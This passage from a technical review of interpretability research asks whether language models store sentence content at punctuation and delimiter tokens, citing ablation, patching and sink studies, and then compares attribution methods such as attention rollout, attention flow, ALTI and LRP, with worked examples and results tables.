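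Two studies from November 2026 offer indirect evidence. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compared reading a linear probe at the last token of a text with scoring every token and taking the maximum or mean. The last token was significantly better in 8 of 12 comparisons and never significantly worse. But the probe's direction $w$ always came from last tokens, so the result may only mean that this direction transfers poorly to other positions. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* measured how Qwen3-4B's representations change across sentence boundaries in stories. Changes in their geometry were concentrated at the last word of the sentence, while the change from one token to the next was largest just afterward. Some of the reorganization may therefore begin before the next sentence does, but geometry alone doesn't show what information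 a vector holds.

Deciding which token is the delimiter can be difficult. Llama 3 merges a period and the paragraph break after it into a single token, which is why Pochinkov and colleagues switched to Gemma for the comparison between positions. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which saves representations at sentence boundaries in stories, flags tokens that also contain the start of the following text. A decoder might recover part of the next sentence from such a token simply because the token includes it.

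### Tags instead of summaries

A delimiter can also do useful work without summarizing anything. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, describe a mechanism they call "catch, tag, and release", after the way marine biologists track fish:

1. A sink catches the attention of the tokens that follow it.
2. Each of these tokens takes most of its head output from the sink, so the head adds nearly the same vector to all of them. This shared vector is the tag.
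3. The tagged tokens continue through the network, and a head in a later layer can pick them out because they share a direction that other tokens lack.

Zhang, Khan and Papyan prove that a two-layer attention model can use this mechanism to average the numbers that come after a separator. Every number $x$ enters as the vector $(x, -1)$ and the separator as $(0, -s)$, where $s$ is very large. In the first layer, the attention score is the dot product of two vectors. A number's score for the separator is therefore $s$, far above its scores for other numbers, and all numbers after the separator attend almost only to it. The value matrix keeps just the second coordinate and flips its sign, so each of these numbers receives $(0, s)$. With $s = 100$, the sequence 9, 5, separator, 2, 4, 6 changes as follows:

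| | 9 | 5 | Separator | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first layer | (9, −1) | (5, −1) | (0, −100) | (2, −1) | (4, −1) | (6, −1) |
| After the first layer | (9, 0) | (5, 0) | (0, 0) | (2, 99) | (4, 99) | (6, 99) |

The second layer compares only second coordinates. The last token attends only to the three tokens tagged with 99, with equal weight on each, so it receives the average of their first coordinates, which is 4.

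The separator gets nearly all the attention in the first layer, but its vector contains nothing about 9 or 5. The tag would be the same if other numbers had come first. The tag marks the tokens after the separator, whereas a summary would describe the tokens before it. If the period after "drawer" worked this way, it would tag "Tom opened the drawer" as one segment, and heavy attention to the period would give no reason to credit "key". A probe on the tagged tokens could identify their segment, but not what the earlier segment was about.

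The evidence that large models do this is suggestive. Zhang, Khan and Papyan show a head with two sinks in layer 3 of Phi-3 Medium. The head's outputs cluster by which sink a token attended to, and similar clusters are still visible in layer 17. The paper's main illustration uses one prompt, and clustering doesn't prove that a later head retrieves tokens by their tags.

They looked for such an effect by compressing the model to half its size with three methods. OATS keeps the parts of the weight matrices that produce the sinks, while Wanda and SparseGPT lose some of the sinks. On MMLU, all three compressed models did about equally well without worked examples in the prompt. The OATS model did better than the others as the number of examples rose to five, and the SparseGPT model didn't benefit from examples at all. This would be expected if tags help a model keep the examples apart, but it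 is weak evidence because the compression methods change much more than the sinks.

The final version of *Attention Sinks* adds probing experiments in which the tags carried meaningful information, such as whether a statement was true. This makes a tag more like a summary. If the sink is the period that ends the statement, its value vector must vary with the words before it, and the tag passes one fact about those words to every token that attends to the period. But a tag that only separates true from false could be the same after "Paris is in France." and "Tokyo is in Japan.", so it wouldn't show which sentence the model had processed.

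Earlier accounts describe sinks as biases or as switches that turn heads off. Zhang, Khan and Papyan think these accounts are right about the first token, but that tagging explains the sinks that appear later. They note that a fixed bias can't explain the later sinks, which depend on the text, and that a switch would need only one sink.

### Deleting punctuation from the text

Razzhigaev and colleagues also tested whether models need the tokens that scored well for context. They deleted punctuation, articles or all stopwords (common function words such as "the" and "and") from the questions in MMLU and from BABILong, a test that scatters short facts among up to 4,000 tokens of text from books. In another version, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to remove only the stopwords and punctuation whose loss would not change the meaning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

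| Test and model | Original | No punctuation | No articles | No stopwords | No stopwords or punctuation | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MMLU** | | | | | | |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.8 | 39.1 | 38.6 | 34.7 | 34.2 | 37.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.3 | 41.1 | 41.3 | 35.9 | 35.0 | 39.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.0 | 41.9 | 41.5 | 36.5 | 35.1 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.2 | 34.8 | 35.6 | 33.2 | 32.2 | 34.6 |
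| **BABILong** | | | | | | |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42.0 | 37.7 | 38.6 | 33.4 | 32.2 | 38.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.3 | 32.2 | 36.8 | 32.4 | 31.4 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.8 | 35.9 | 38.9 | 33.1 | 30.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.6 | 33.3 | 34.8 | 32.6 | 32.2 | 30.8 |

Without punctuation, accuracy fell by 0.7 to 1.4 points on MMLU and by 2.9 to 5.1 points on BABILong. Razzhigaev and colleagues conclude that models often store important context in punctuation tokens. The larger losses on BABILong's long texts fit that conclusion, since stored summaries help more when the facts are far away.

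Other results in the table fit this explanation less well. Determiners, of which articles are the most common, were among the tokens that held the most context, but deleting articles didn't lower Llama-3-8B's score on BABILong and lowered Mistral's by only half a point. On the same test, Mistral and Qwen scored slightly lower when GPT-4o carefully chose what to delete than when every stopword and punctuation mark was deleted. If the damage came from losing places to store context, GPT-4o's version should have done better, because it lost fewer of them.

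Deleting a token also changes the text, and this alone could explain a loss of accuracy. Without its first period, the example from the beginning becomes "The key is in the drawer Tom opened the drawer." A reader will take "the drawer Tom opened" as one phrase and then get stuck on the last two words. Deleting "in" would remove the relation between the key and the drawer. Even if the meaning survives, the later tokens move to earlier positions, a sink may disappear, and the model has to process text unlike most of its training data. GPT-4o's selection reduces the loss of meaning but none of these other changes.

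Removing the period can also make a test miss storage that normally happens there. A model that usually stores a sentence at its period could store it at the last word when there is no period, and accuracy would stay high. A test of storage has to leave the words in place and change only the period's vector. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) does this by setting that vector to zero partway through the network.

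## Does the model use what is stored at delimiters?

Zeroing a delimiter's vector tests necessity. If the model then fails at a task it could do before, it needed something about that vector. To test sufficiency, the experimenter keeps the delimiters' vectors, sets all the others to zero, and checks whether the model still succeeds.

A period can fail the first test even when the model normally uses what is stored there, because later tokens may be able to get the same information from the words. A period that stores nothing can also pass if it is a sink, because zeroing a sink changes how much attention every other token receives, and the damage can look just like the loss of a summary.

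Delimiters also affect a model in ways that probably have little to do with storage. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt. Across 30 characters, accuracy on MMLU varied by 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o scored 79% with "@" and 33% with "?". When the prompt named the separator, Qwen2.5-7B gained 14 points, which suggests the model had misread the layout.

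### Zeroing punctuation in three models

Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, ran both tests on GPT-2 small, a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek coding model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The models had to answer logic puzzles with "true", "false" or "unknown". A short puzzle reads "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" At first the models were right only 27% to 45% of the time, so Chauhan and colleagues fine-tuned them on such puzzles, which raised their accuracy to 93% to 96%.

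To test whether punctuation was necessary, researchers set the vectors at the periods and the question mark to zero after a chosen layer and let the remaining layers run. To test whether it was sufficient, they set all the other vectors to zero instead. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in 5 of GPT-2's 12 layers. In DeepSeek, which has 24 layers, it was sufficient in the first and last layers but necessary only in the first. In Gemma, it was sufficient in three of the later layers, but no layer met both conditions.

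GPT-2's five layers are its last five, and in those layers the question mark alone passed both tests. This is weak evidence of storage at delimiters. The question comes at the end of the prompt, so the model presumably produces its answer from the question mark's position. In late layers, the output depends on that position whatever token it contains.

The periods alone were necessary but not sufficient in the first five layers, and sufficient in layer 7 (counting from 0). Chauhan and colleagues suggest that information passes from the periods to the question mark in layer 7. It is odd that the periods were sufficient there, because the causal mask prevents a period from containing information about a later question. A model left with only these periods shouldn't have access to what was asked. Perhaps some prompts had a period after the question, or the facts alone were often enough to infer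 the answer.

Results from layer 4 of GPT-2 show why a drop in accuracy doesn't prove that information was lost. When Chauhan and colleagues kept only the question mark's vector, accuracy was high, so that vector contained enough information to answer. But accuracy was low when they zeroed only the periods, which left the question mark's vector intact. To find out why, they kept the question mark, zeroed the periods, and restored a growing share of the other tokens, from one in 15 to four in five. Accuracy fell as they restored more. Chauhan and colleagues think the other tokens "dilute" the question mark. If so, zeroing the periods lowered accuracy by upsetting the balance between positions, as removing a sink would.

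Chauhan and colleagues didn't zero a comparable set of ordinary words, so it is unclear whether punctuation matters more than other tokens. The differences between the models are also hard to interpret. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that models with shorter context windows rely more on periods, but they give windows of about 1,000 tokens for GPT-2, 8,000 for Gemma and 16,000 for DeepSeek, which doesn't match the order of the results. Fine-tuning may be a better explanation. They retrained all of GPT-2's weights but trained only small added matrices in the other two models, so GPT-2 had more opportunity to learn to gather information at periods. Chauhan and Geiger had already found, in *GPT-2 Small Fine-Tuned on Logical Reasoning Summarizes Information on Punctuation Tokens*, that GPT-2 gathers facts and rules there, but that model had also been fine-tuned on these puzzles.

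### Replacing the delimiter instead of removing it

Activation patching is a better test because it keeps the delimiter and changes only the sentence its vector comes from. In the example, the period after "drawer" gets the vector from the period after "basket". The new vector comes from the same punctuation mark in the same position, so if the period was a sink before, it should still be one. Any content that depends on the sentence changes.

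The arithmetic is simplest in a single head whose attention weights the experimenter holds fixed. If the period is at position $p$, replacing its value vector $v_p$ with $v'_p$ changes the head's output by

$$\Delta o_i = \alpha_{ip}\,(v'_p - v_p).$$

A pure sink has nearly the same value vector after every sentence, so this change is close to zero even if the sink receives 80% of the attention. Patching should therefore have an effect only if the period holds something specific to its sentence. Masking the period also increases all the other weights, so it can disrupt the output even if the period holds nothing. A patching result is most convincing when the answer moves toward the other sentence, since disruption alone would not specifically favor "basket". A patch with no effect is harder to interpret, because the model may have a summary at the period and still get the same facts from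 the words.

Chauhan and colleagues ran this test on the first period in their prompts. One prompt begins "Dave is nice." and another "Ben is purple." They copied the period's vector from the second prompt into the first after a chosen layer and asked "Is Ben purple?" In DeepSeek, the answers matched the second prompt a little over 20% of the time in the first layers, about 60% in layer 4, and about 20% in later layers. The match rate also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, while Gemma's answers hardly changed.

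They also swapped the words of the first sentence without its period. In all three models, this worked well in the earliest layers and much less well later. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek, the decline came at the layers where swapping the period worked best, as one would expect if information had moved from the words to the period. In Gemma, the information must have moved elsewhere, perhaps straight to the question. Some test questions only check that the original fact is gone, and a patch that erased the fact without replacing it could pass those, so DeepSeek's 60% may overstate how much content moved.

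### Sentiment at commas and periods

In *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024) made the test stricter by also holding the attention weights fixed, and they did not fine-tune the models. In one of their stories, Carl hates parties and Jack loves them. The text ends with "Jack feels very", and the model should assign a higher probability to a word like "excited" than to one like "nervous".

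Tigges and colleagues ran the model on a second version with the preferences reversed, then copied value vectors from one run into the other. In Pythia-2.8b, replacing the values at the two commas and two periods that follow the preferences reduced the model's lean toward the right mood by 37%. Replacing the values at the words before the commas, while keeping the values at the punctuation unchanged, reduced it by 38%. They repeated the experiment in six other models. In the table, a change of more than 100% means the model's lean reversed.

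| Model | All values replaced | Words before the commas | Commas and periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8b | −75% | −38% | −37% |
| Pythia-6.9b | −152% | −46% | −68% |
| Mistral-7b | −155% | −16% | −100% |
| Gemma-2b | −152% | −68% | −42% |
| Gemma-7b | −120% | −42% | −52% |
| Qwen-1.8b | −181% | −71% | −72% |
| Qwen-7b | −145% | −32% | −36% |

Punctuation had a larger effect than words in five of the seven models, and in Mistral the effect was about six times as large. Losing a sink can't explain this, because the weights stayed the same and the new vectors came from the same punctuation marks. This is the best evidence that ordinary language models use information about a sentence stored at its delimiters.

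Gemma-2b depended on punctuation in Tigges and colleagues' study, although the Gemma model of the same size in Chauhan and colleagues' study did not. The two studies used different tasks and interventions. Chauhan and colleagues changed one period after one layer, when later tokens might already have received information from it, whereas Tigges and colleagues changed four punctuation marks at once.

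But sentiment is a single property with only two values in these stories. The models might store "likes parties" or "dislikes parties" at a comma and never use anything like the word-by-word record that McCoy and colleagues decoded from periods.

The periods also had a larger effect, relative to everything before them in the sentence, when Tigges and colleagues inserted more irrelevant text after each preference. The ratio of the two effects was 0.29 without extra text, 0.63 with 10 extra tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22. This fits the larger losses that Razzhigaev and colleagues measured on long texts when they deleted punctuation, though these ratios come from one kind of artificial story.

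Information stored at the comma often reached the answer indirectly. In Pythia-2.8b, heads at the second "Jack" and at "feels" attended to the comma after Jack's preference, and later heads at the final token attended mostly to "Jack" and "feels". Attention from the final token alone would therefore understate the comma's influence. In GPT-2 small, the corresponding circuit gathered the sentiment of a short film review at the second "movie", without needing a delimiter. Models can evidently use other neutral tokens for storage too.

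Tigges and colleagues also tested natural text. They took sentences from film reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8b had correctly classified as positive or negative, so accuracy started at 100%, and guessing would give 50%. Using artificial reviews, they searched for a direction $d$ along which swapping vectors between positive and negative reviews changed the output most. To remove sentiment from a vector $h$, they replaced its component along $d$ with the average one:

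$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d + m\,d,$$

where $m$ is the mean of $h \cdot d$ over many texts. They did this in every layer.

| What they replaced with an average | Accuracy | Change in lean toward the right label |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, at all tokens | 62% | −71% |
| A random direction, at all tokens | over 99% | under 1% |
| Sentiment, at commas only | 82% | −18% |
| The whole vector, at commas only | 81% | −17% |

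They conclude that nearly half of the sentiment direction's effect passes through commas. This is correct for accuracy, where the commas account for 18 of the 38 points lost. The paper's first version, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), gives the same drops as 36% and 76% of the accuracy above chance. The commas account for only about a quarter of the effect on how strongly the model favors the right label.

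The last row is further evidence against the sink explanation. Each comma received the average vector of all commas in that layer, so the model still had an ordinary comma to attend to. The model lost only the information that distinguishes one comma from another, and removing sentiment alone did about as much damage as this replacement.

### Label words in worked examples

Models can also store information about a worked example at its last word, the label. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, gave GPT2-XL and GPT-J prompts with one worked example per class, such as a film review followed by "Sentiment: Positive", and then a new text to classify. Like a period, a label comes after the text it might summarize, though it isn't a delimiter because it has a meaning of its own.

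They first blocked the label words from attending to anything before them. Doing this in the first five layers changed the models' predictions substantially, while doing it in the last five had almost no effect. Isolating random other words also had almost no effect. The intervention stops a label word from gathering information but leaves the word in place. Isolating a token can have side effects, and Li and colleagues created a sink in Llama-2 that way. But such effects should have appeared with the random words too.

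To test whether the label words' vectors were enough on their own, Wang and colleagues saved them from every layer and discarded most of the worked examples. The models also needed the vectors of formatting words such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:". Without these, the models tended to predict common words like "the" instead of a label. The table gives the average accuracy on four classification tasks.

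| What the model keeps of the worked examples | GPT2-XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 51.9% | 56.8% |
| Vectors of the label words and formatting | 45.0% | 55.6% |
| Only the text of the label words and formatting | 38.8% | 40.8% |
| Vectors of random words and formatting | 40.0% | 31.5% |
| The same, with the best of 20 random sets | 41.7% | 52.3% |

The third row contains the same words as the second, but the model processed them without the rest of the examples. The 15-point difference for GPT-J is therefore good evidence that it used information from the rest of the examples stored in the saved vectors. It also stores such information outside the label words, since the best random set came within about three points of them.

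In deep layers, the attention weights from the last position to the label words also predicted which label the model would choose, with an AUC of nearly 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But Wang and colleagues didn't replace a label word's vector with the one the same label word has after a different example, so we can't tell from their results which details of an example the model uses.

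### Keeping only the separators

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SepLLM*, used longer prompts to test whether separators are enough without the earlier text between them. Their method, also called SepLLM, lets each token attend only to the first few tokens, the most recent ones, and all the separators in between, such as periods, commas and newlines. They first applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct without further training and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with eight worked examples in the prompt, and on MMLU with five. Every restricted version in the table keeps the first three tokens.

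| What else each token can attend to | GSM8K | MMLU | Share of the cache used (GSM8K, MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 77.8% | 65.7% | 100%, 100% |
| Separators and the last 256 tokens | 77.2% | 64.7% | 47%, 45% |
| The last 256 tokens | 69.7% | 62.1% | 26%, 38% |
| The last 380 tokens | 70.9% | 63.4% | 48%, 53% |
| Every fourth token and the last 256 | 72.7% | 62.9% | 49%, 53% |

The restriction lowered scores by 0.6 points on GSM8K and 1.0 on MMLU with the separators, and by 8.1 and 3.6 without them. The number of tokens doesn't explain the difference, since the versions in the last two rows used more memory than SepLLM and did worse. In another comparison, reducing the separators from four kinds to two shrank the cache only from 38% to 36% of its full size, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 76.7% to 70.7%.

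Three other compression methods, which choose tokens largely by the attention they receive, scored between 75.8% and 76.5% on GSM8K while using as much memory as SepLLM. Keeping separators therefore worked slightly better than keeping heavily attended tokens, though the two sets probably overlap.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the separators contain condensed versions of the segments before them. Losing a sink is less likely to explain their results than those of many other removal tests, because every version keeps the first tokens, where the main sink is. The known secondary sinks are also unlikely to explain them, since they didn't appear in the closely related Llama 3.1. But Chen and colleagues only kept or dropped separators and never exchanged their vectors, so they can't rule out that the separators play some other structural role.

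GSM8K is also a limited test of what the separators store. The last 256 tokens made up about a quarter of the cache, so the texts were about 1,000 tokens long, or roughly 110 tokens for each worked example and for the problem itself. The model could therefore usually still attend to every word of the problem. The separators only had to preserve the benefit of the worked examples, and some of that benefit may come from the examples' layout rather than their content.

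In a harder test, the model must answer a question about a sentence hidden earlier in a long text. Llama with SepLLM usually found the sentence, and Chen and colleagues take this as proof that the separators had stored it. But for this test they let the first two and last two layers attend to everything, so the model could still read the sentence directly.

### Training a model to store sentences at delimiters

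If a model is trained with later tokens unable to attend to distant words, training rewards it for storing those words' content at the separators. Good performance then shows that a transformer can learn to pool content there, but not that models trained without the restriction do so.

Chen and colleagues trained models with 160 million parameters from scratch in this way. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, the version with separators and 64 recent tokens was right 29.0% of the time, compared with 26.7% without the separators and 33.3% with full attention. Accuracy rose to 33.2% with separators and 128 recent tokens.

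An existing model adapts quickly to SepLLM. After 200 steps of fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SepLLM scored 77.6% on GSM8K, compared with 77.3% for the original model. The base version needed 500 steps and scored 56.0%, compared with 54.4%. These small gains may come from the fine-tuning data, which the original models did not train on.

Liu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Think in Sentences*, left attention unrestricted and added a special marker after every sentence. They first added markers only to the prompt, where the worked examples led the model to write them in its own answer as well. On DROP, a reading test that requires combining facts from a paragraph, Qwen2-7B's accuracy rose from 38.1% to 50.6% and Llama 3 8B's from 46.4% to 53.2%. Larger models gained less. DeepSeek-V3, for example, rose from 75.1% to 79.1% on DROP and by only 0.3 points on GSM8K. Accuracy fell slightly in 2 of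 16 combinations of model and test.

The same number of markers helped less at random positions, and markers at fixed intervals worked best when they were 32 to 64 tokens apart, about the length of a sentence in these tests. This would make sense if the models gathered information from each sentence at its marker. But a marker also gives the model another position at which to compute, and it may lead the model to write its answer in clearer steps.

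Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on text with markers. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on ordinary text and, separately, with ten "pause" tokens, which give it extra positions but don't mark sentences.

| Fine-tuning | GSM8K | DROP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 72.5% | 48.5% | 59.0% |
| Ten pause tokens | 75.4% | 56.0% | 56.1% |
| Sentence markers | 74.9% | 54.3% | 60.1% |
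| Sentence markers, but none in the test input | 71.4% | 50.9% | not tested |

Pause tokens helped more than sentence markers on GSM8K and DROP, so the extra positions might account for much of the gain on these tests. On MMLU, pause tokens lowered accuracy and sentence markers raised it. The model fine-tuned with sentence markers lost more than three points on both GSM8K and DROP when its input had no markers, so fine-tuning had made it partly dependent on them.

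The markers also drew more attention from the last token of each sentence than ordinary punctuation did. Liu and colleagues did not intervene on the markers' vectors and leave causal analysis to future work. Replacing a marker's vector with one from a different sentence would test whether the model uses the information stored in the marker or only benefits from the marker's presence.

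## If a delimiter is attended, which earlier words deserve the credit?

In the running example, the last "the" puts 0.15 of its attention on the period after "drawer". The credit for that weight may belong to the words of the sentence the period ends, to an earlier sentence that the period attended to, or to no word at all. Effective attention and contribution weights correct a token's credit within one layer, but they don't divide that credit among the earlier words that contributed to the token's vector.

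### How much of a token stays at its position

Brunner and colleagues measured how quickly BERT mixes tokens. They took 408 pairs of sentences, with 58 tokens per pair on average, and calculated how sensitive the vector at each position was to every input token. The contribution of token $i$ to the vector $e_j^l$ at position $j$ after layer $l$ is its share of the total sensitivity:

$$c_{ij}^l = \frac{\|\partial e_j^l/\partial x_i\|}{\sum_k \|\partial e_j^l/\partial x_k\|},$$

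where $x_i$ is the input vector of token $i$.

| After layer | Median contribution of the position's own token | Positions where another token contributes more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 (last) | 10.7% | 30% |

Most of the remaining influence came from nearby tokens, although the share from distant tokens grew in deeper layers. The vector at [CLS] was an exception, since it depended most on the tokens just before and just after the first [SEP]. In the paper's sample text, the token before that [SEP] is a period.

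Even so, Brunner and colleagues recovered the original token 93% of the time. They trained a linear map from the last layer's vectors back to the input vectors, then picked the closest match among the tokens of the same text. A small component is therefore enough to identify a token, and a vector recognizable as a period can still depend mostly on other words.

These percentages measure sensitivity, not stored content. They also come from a model that attends in both directions, so they may differ in models that generate text.

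### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input words. Both account for the residual connection, the step that adds the heads' output to the vector already at a position. Abnar and Zuidema give the old vector and the new output half the credit each. If $A$ is a layer's matrix of attention weights, averaged over its heads, and $I$ is the identity matrix, they use

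$$\hat A = 0.5A + 0.5I.$$

Attention rollout multiplies these matrices from the last layer down to the first:

$$R = \hat A^{(L)}\,\hat A^{(L-1)} \cdots \hat A^{(1)}.$$

Here is an example of how this passes credit through a period, using a two-layer model with invented weights. In the first layer, the period attends to "key" with weight 0.4, to "in" with 0.1, to "drawer" with 0.3 and to itself with 0.2. Every other token attends only to itself. In the second layer, the last "the" attends to the period with weight 0.6 and to itself with 0.4.

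With the residual connection included, the period's first-layer weights are 0.20 on "key", 0.05 on "in", 0.15 on "drawer" and 0.60 on itself. In the second layer, the last "the" has weights of 0.30 on the period and 0.70 on itself. Rollout multiplies the period's first-layer weights by 0.30, so "key" gets 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06.

| | Attention in the second layer | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| "key" | 0 | 0.060 | 0.20 |
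| "in" | 0 | 0.015 | 0.05 |
| "drawer" | 0 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Period | 0.60 | 0.180 | 0.30 |
| Last "the" | 0.40 | 0.700 | 0.70 |

Attention flow, the other method, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and finds the largest amount that could flow between the last position and each word. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, which for "key" is 0.20. Flow scores each word separately, so the words and the period get a total of 0.70 here even though they all share one pipe with a capacity of 0.30.

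Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a six-layer transformer that they trained to predict whether a missing verb was singular or plural. They replaced each word with an "unknown" token and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for the last layer's attention weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The first layer's attention reached 0.69, perhaps because the vectors hadn't been mixed yet. On DistilBERT, a larger pretrained model, they compared the scores with gradients instead. All the correlations were low, at 0.09 for the last layer's attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

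### How a sink corrupts rollout

Neither method considers value vectors, so a sink can take credit for information it never supplied. Suppose the text also has a start token, which takes 0.80 of the period's attention in the first layer. The period's other weights shrink to a fifth of their previous size. Suppose too that the start token's value vector is zero, while the other value vectors and the period's own vector all have length 1 and point the same way. The period's new vector then has length 1.2, with 1 from the residual connection and 0.2 from attention. Dividing the credit in these proportions in the first layer gives the last column:

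| | Rollout | Rollout with vector lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Start token | 0.120 | 0 |
| "key" | 0.012 | 0.020 |
| "in" | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| "drawer" | 0.009 | 0.015 |
| Period | 0.156 | 0.260 |
| Last "the" | 0.700 | 0.700 |

Rollout gives the start token five times as much credit as the three words together, although the start token added nothing. Leaving it out of the ranking would only partly fix this, because the words and their period would still have a credit of 0.18 instead of 0.30. Rollout counts attention as half of each new vector, but here attention supplied only a sixth.

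The error grows with depth. In a model with a causal mask, credit that reaches the start token never leaves it. If every other position gives it a weight of $\alpha$ in each of $L$ layers, the share of credit left for all other tokens is

$$\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{2}\right)^L.$$

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and its first token receives 71% of the attention on average. With these numbers, less than a millionth of the credit would remain for the rest of the text.

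Abnar and Zuidema used models without a causal mask, but they anticipated the bias toward early tokens that Jin and colleagues later found in models with one. They suggested adjusting for how many positions can attend to each token. That adjustment wouldn't correct for a sink's short value vector or help with a sink in the middle of a text.

### Adding value vectors and normalization

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, kept the multiplication across layers but replaced the attention weights. Their method, ALTI, uses an earlier result by Kobayashi's group, which splits the vector $y_i$ that leaves the attention step into one part per token:

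$$y_i = \sum_j T_i(x_j) + \text{constant}.$$

The part $T_i(x_j)$ contains token $j$'s weighted value vectors from all heads, after normalization. For $j = i$ it also contains the residual connection's contribution, so there is no need to assume that this contribution is half of the total.

ALTI then scores each part by how close it comes to the whole:

$$c_{ij} \propto \max\big(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_i(x_j)\|_1\big),$$

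scaled so that the scores at each position sum to 1. If a sink adds a zero vector, its distance from $y_i$ is exactly $\|y_i\|_1$ and its score is 0, as it should be. But a sink whose vector points away from the output also scores 0, although removing it would change the output. The distance is a sum of absolute differences because squaring them would let a few enormous coordinates dominate.

Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI by measuring how much the predicted probability changed when they removed tokens. For comprehensiveness, they deleted up to half of the tokens, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and a higher score is better. For sufficiency, they kept only those tokens, and a lower score is better. The table shows the average change for BERT on two sets of film reviews. GlobEnc is a version of rollout that uses the lengths of the vectors, and integrated gradients is a saliency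 method.

| Method | Short reviews: comprehensiveness | Short reviews: sufficiency | Long reviews: comprehensiveness | Long reviews: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.270 | 0.090 | 0.185 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.125 | 0.207 | 0.117 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.084 | 0.214 | 0.060 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.044 | 0.308 | 0.031 |

Every method deleted the same share of tokens, so none could score better by keeping more of the text, a problem Huang and Chan found in other tests. Much of ALTI's advantage comes from the directions of the vectors. When Ferrando and colleagues scored the same vectors by length alone, comprehensiveness on the short reviews was only 0.134.

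ALTI leaves out the feed-forward networks and stops at the last layer's vector, so it gives a word the same score whichever answer a user wants to explain. A later extension, ALTI-Logit, traces the score of a particular answer instead.

### Passing relevance back through attention

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also starts from the score of one answer, but it works backward through the whole network. At each step, it divides the relevance of an output among the inputs in proportion to what they added. If $z_j = \sum_i w_{ji}x_i$, then

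$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}\,x_i}{z_j}\,R_j.$$

Attention is harder to handle because a head multiplies the attention weight by the value vector, and both depend on the text. One variant, CP-LRP, treats the weights as constants and gives all the relevance to the values. The relevance that reaches the period's value vector then passes back to the words that contributed to the period's vector in earlier layers.

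Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, divide the relevance equally between the weight and the value. The weight's half continues through the softmax to the query and the key. AttnLRP can therefore credit "opened" for causing a head to look at the period, even if the head copied nothing from "opened". For the attention score $z_j$ that produced the weight $\alpha_j$, the softmax rule is

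$$R(z_j) = z_j\Big(R(\alpha_j) - \alpha_j \sum_k R(\alpha_k)\Big).$$

If a sink's value vector is zero, $R(\alpha_j)$ is zero, but the second term is not. Suppose the sink has a score of 2 and a weight of 0.80, and the relevance of all the weights sums to 1. The sink's score then gets a relevance of 2 × (0 − 0.80) = −1.6. The negative sign makes sense because a higher score for the sink would weaken everything else the head passes on. AttnLRP can thus capture how a sink scales the rest of the head's output, which CP-LRP and ALTI ignore.

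The equal split is a convention, however, and *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can make each input's share of the credit depend on the order of multiplication. Take $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$. If a network calculates $(2 \times 3) \times 4$, the rule gives the three inputs 6, 6 and 12. If it calculates $2 \times (3 \times 4)$, they get 12, 6 and 6. In either order, setting any input to zero would remove the full 24. The paper confirms the problem in a small attention model without a softmax. In ordinary attention, the softmax fixes the order, so the example doesn't show how large the errors are there.

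They also compared both variants with leave-one-out on BERT. CP-LRP matched leave-one-out more closely, mainly because it skips the softmax in the middle and late layers. AttnLRP's softmax rule could be more useful in the early layers. They suggest that this rule fails when several scores are large but similar. The rule estimates the effect of a tiny change, whereas leave-one-out makes a large change by removing a word.

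### Comparisons on newer models

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, compared the methods on about 29,000 natural sentences. The models had to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, so a good method should give the verb's subject a high score. The table shows how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens when the model chose correctly.

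| Model | ALTI-Logit | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | Gradient×input | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 86.7% | 73.8% | 70.5% | 26.2% | 27.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | 88.5% | 82.3% | 77.9% | 32.1% | 27.7% |
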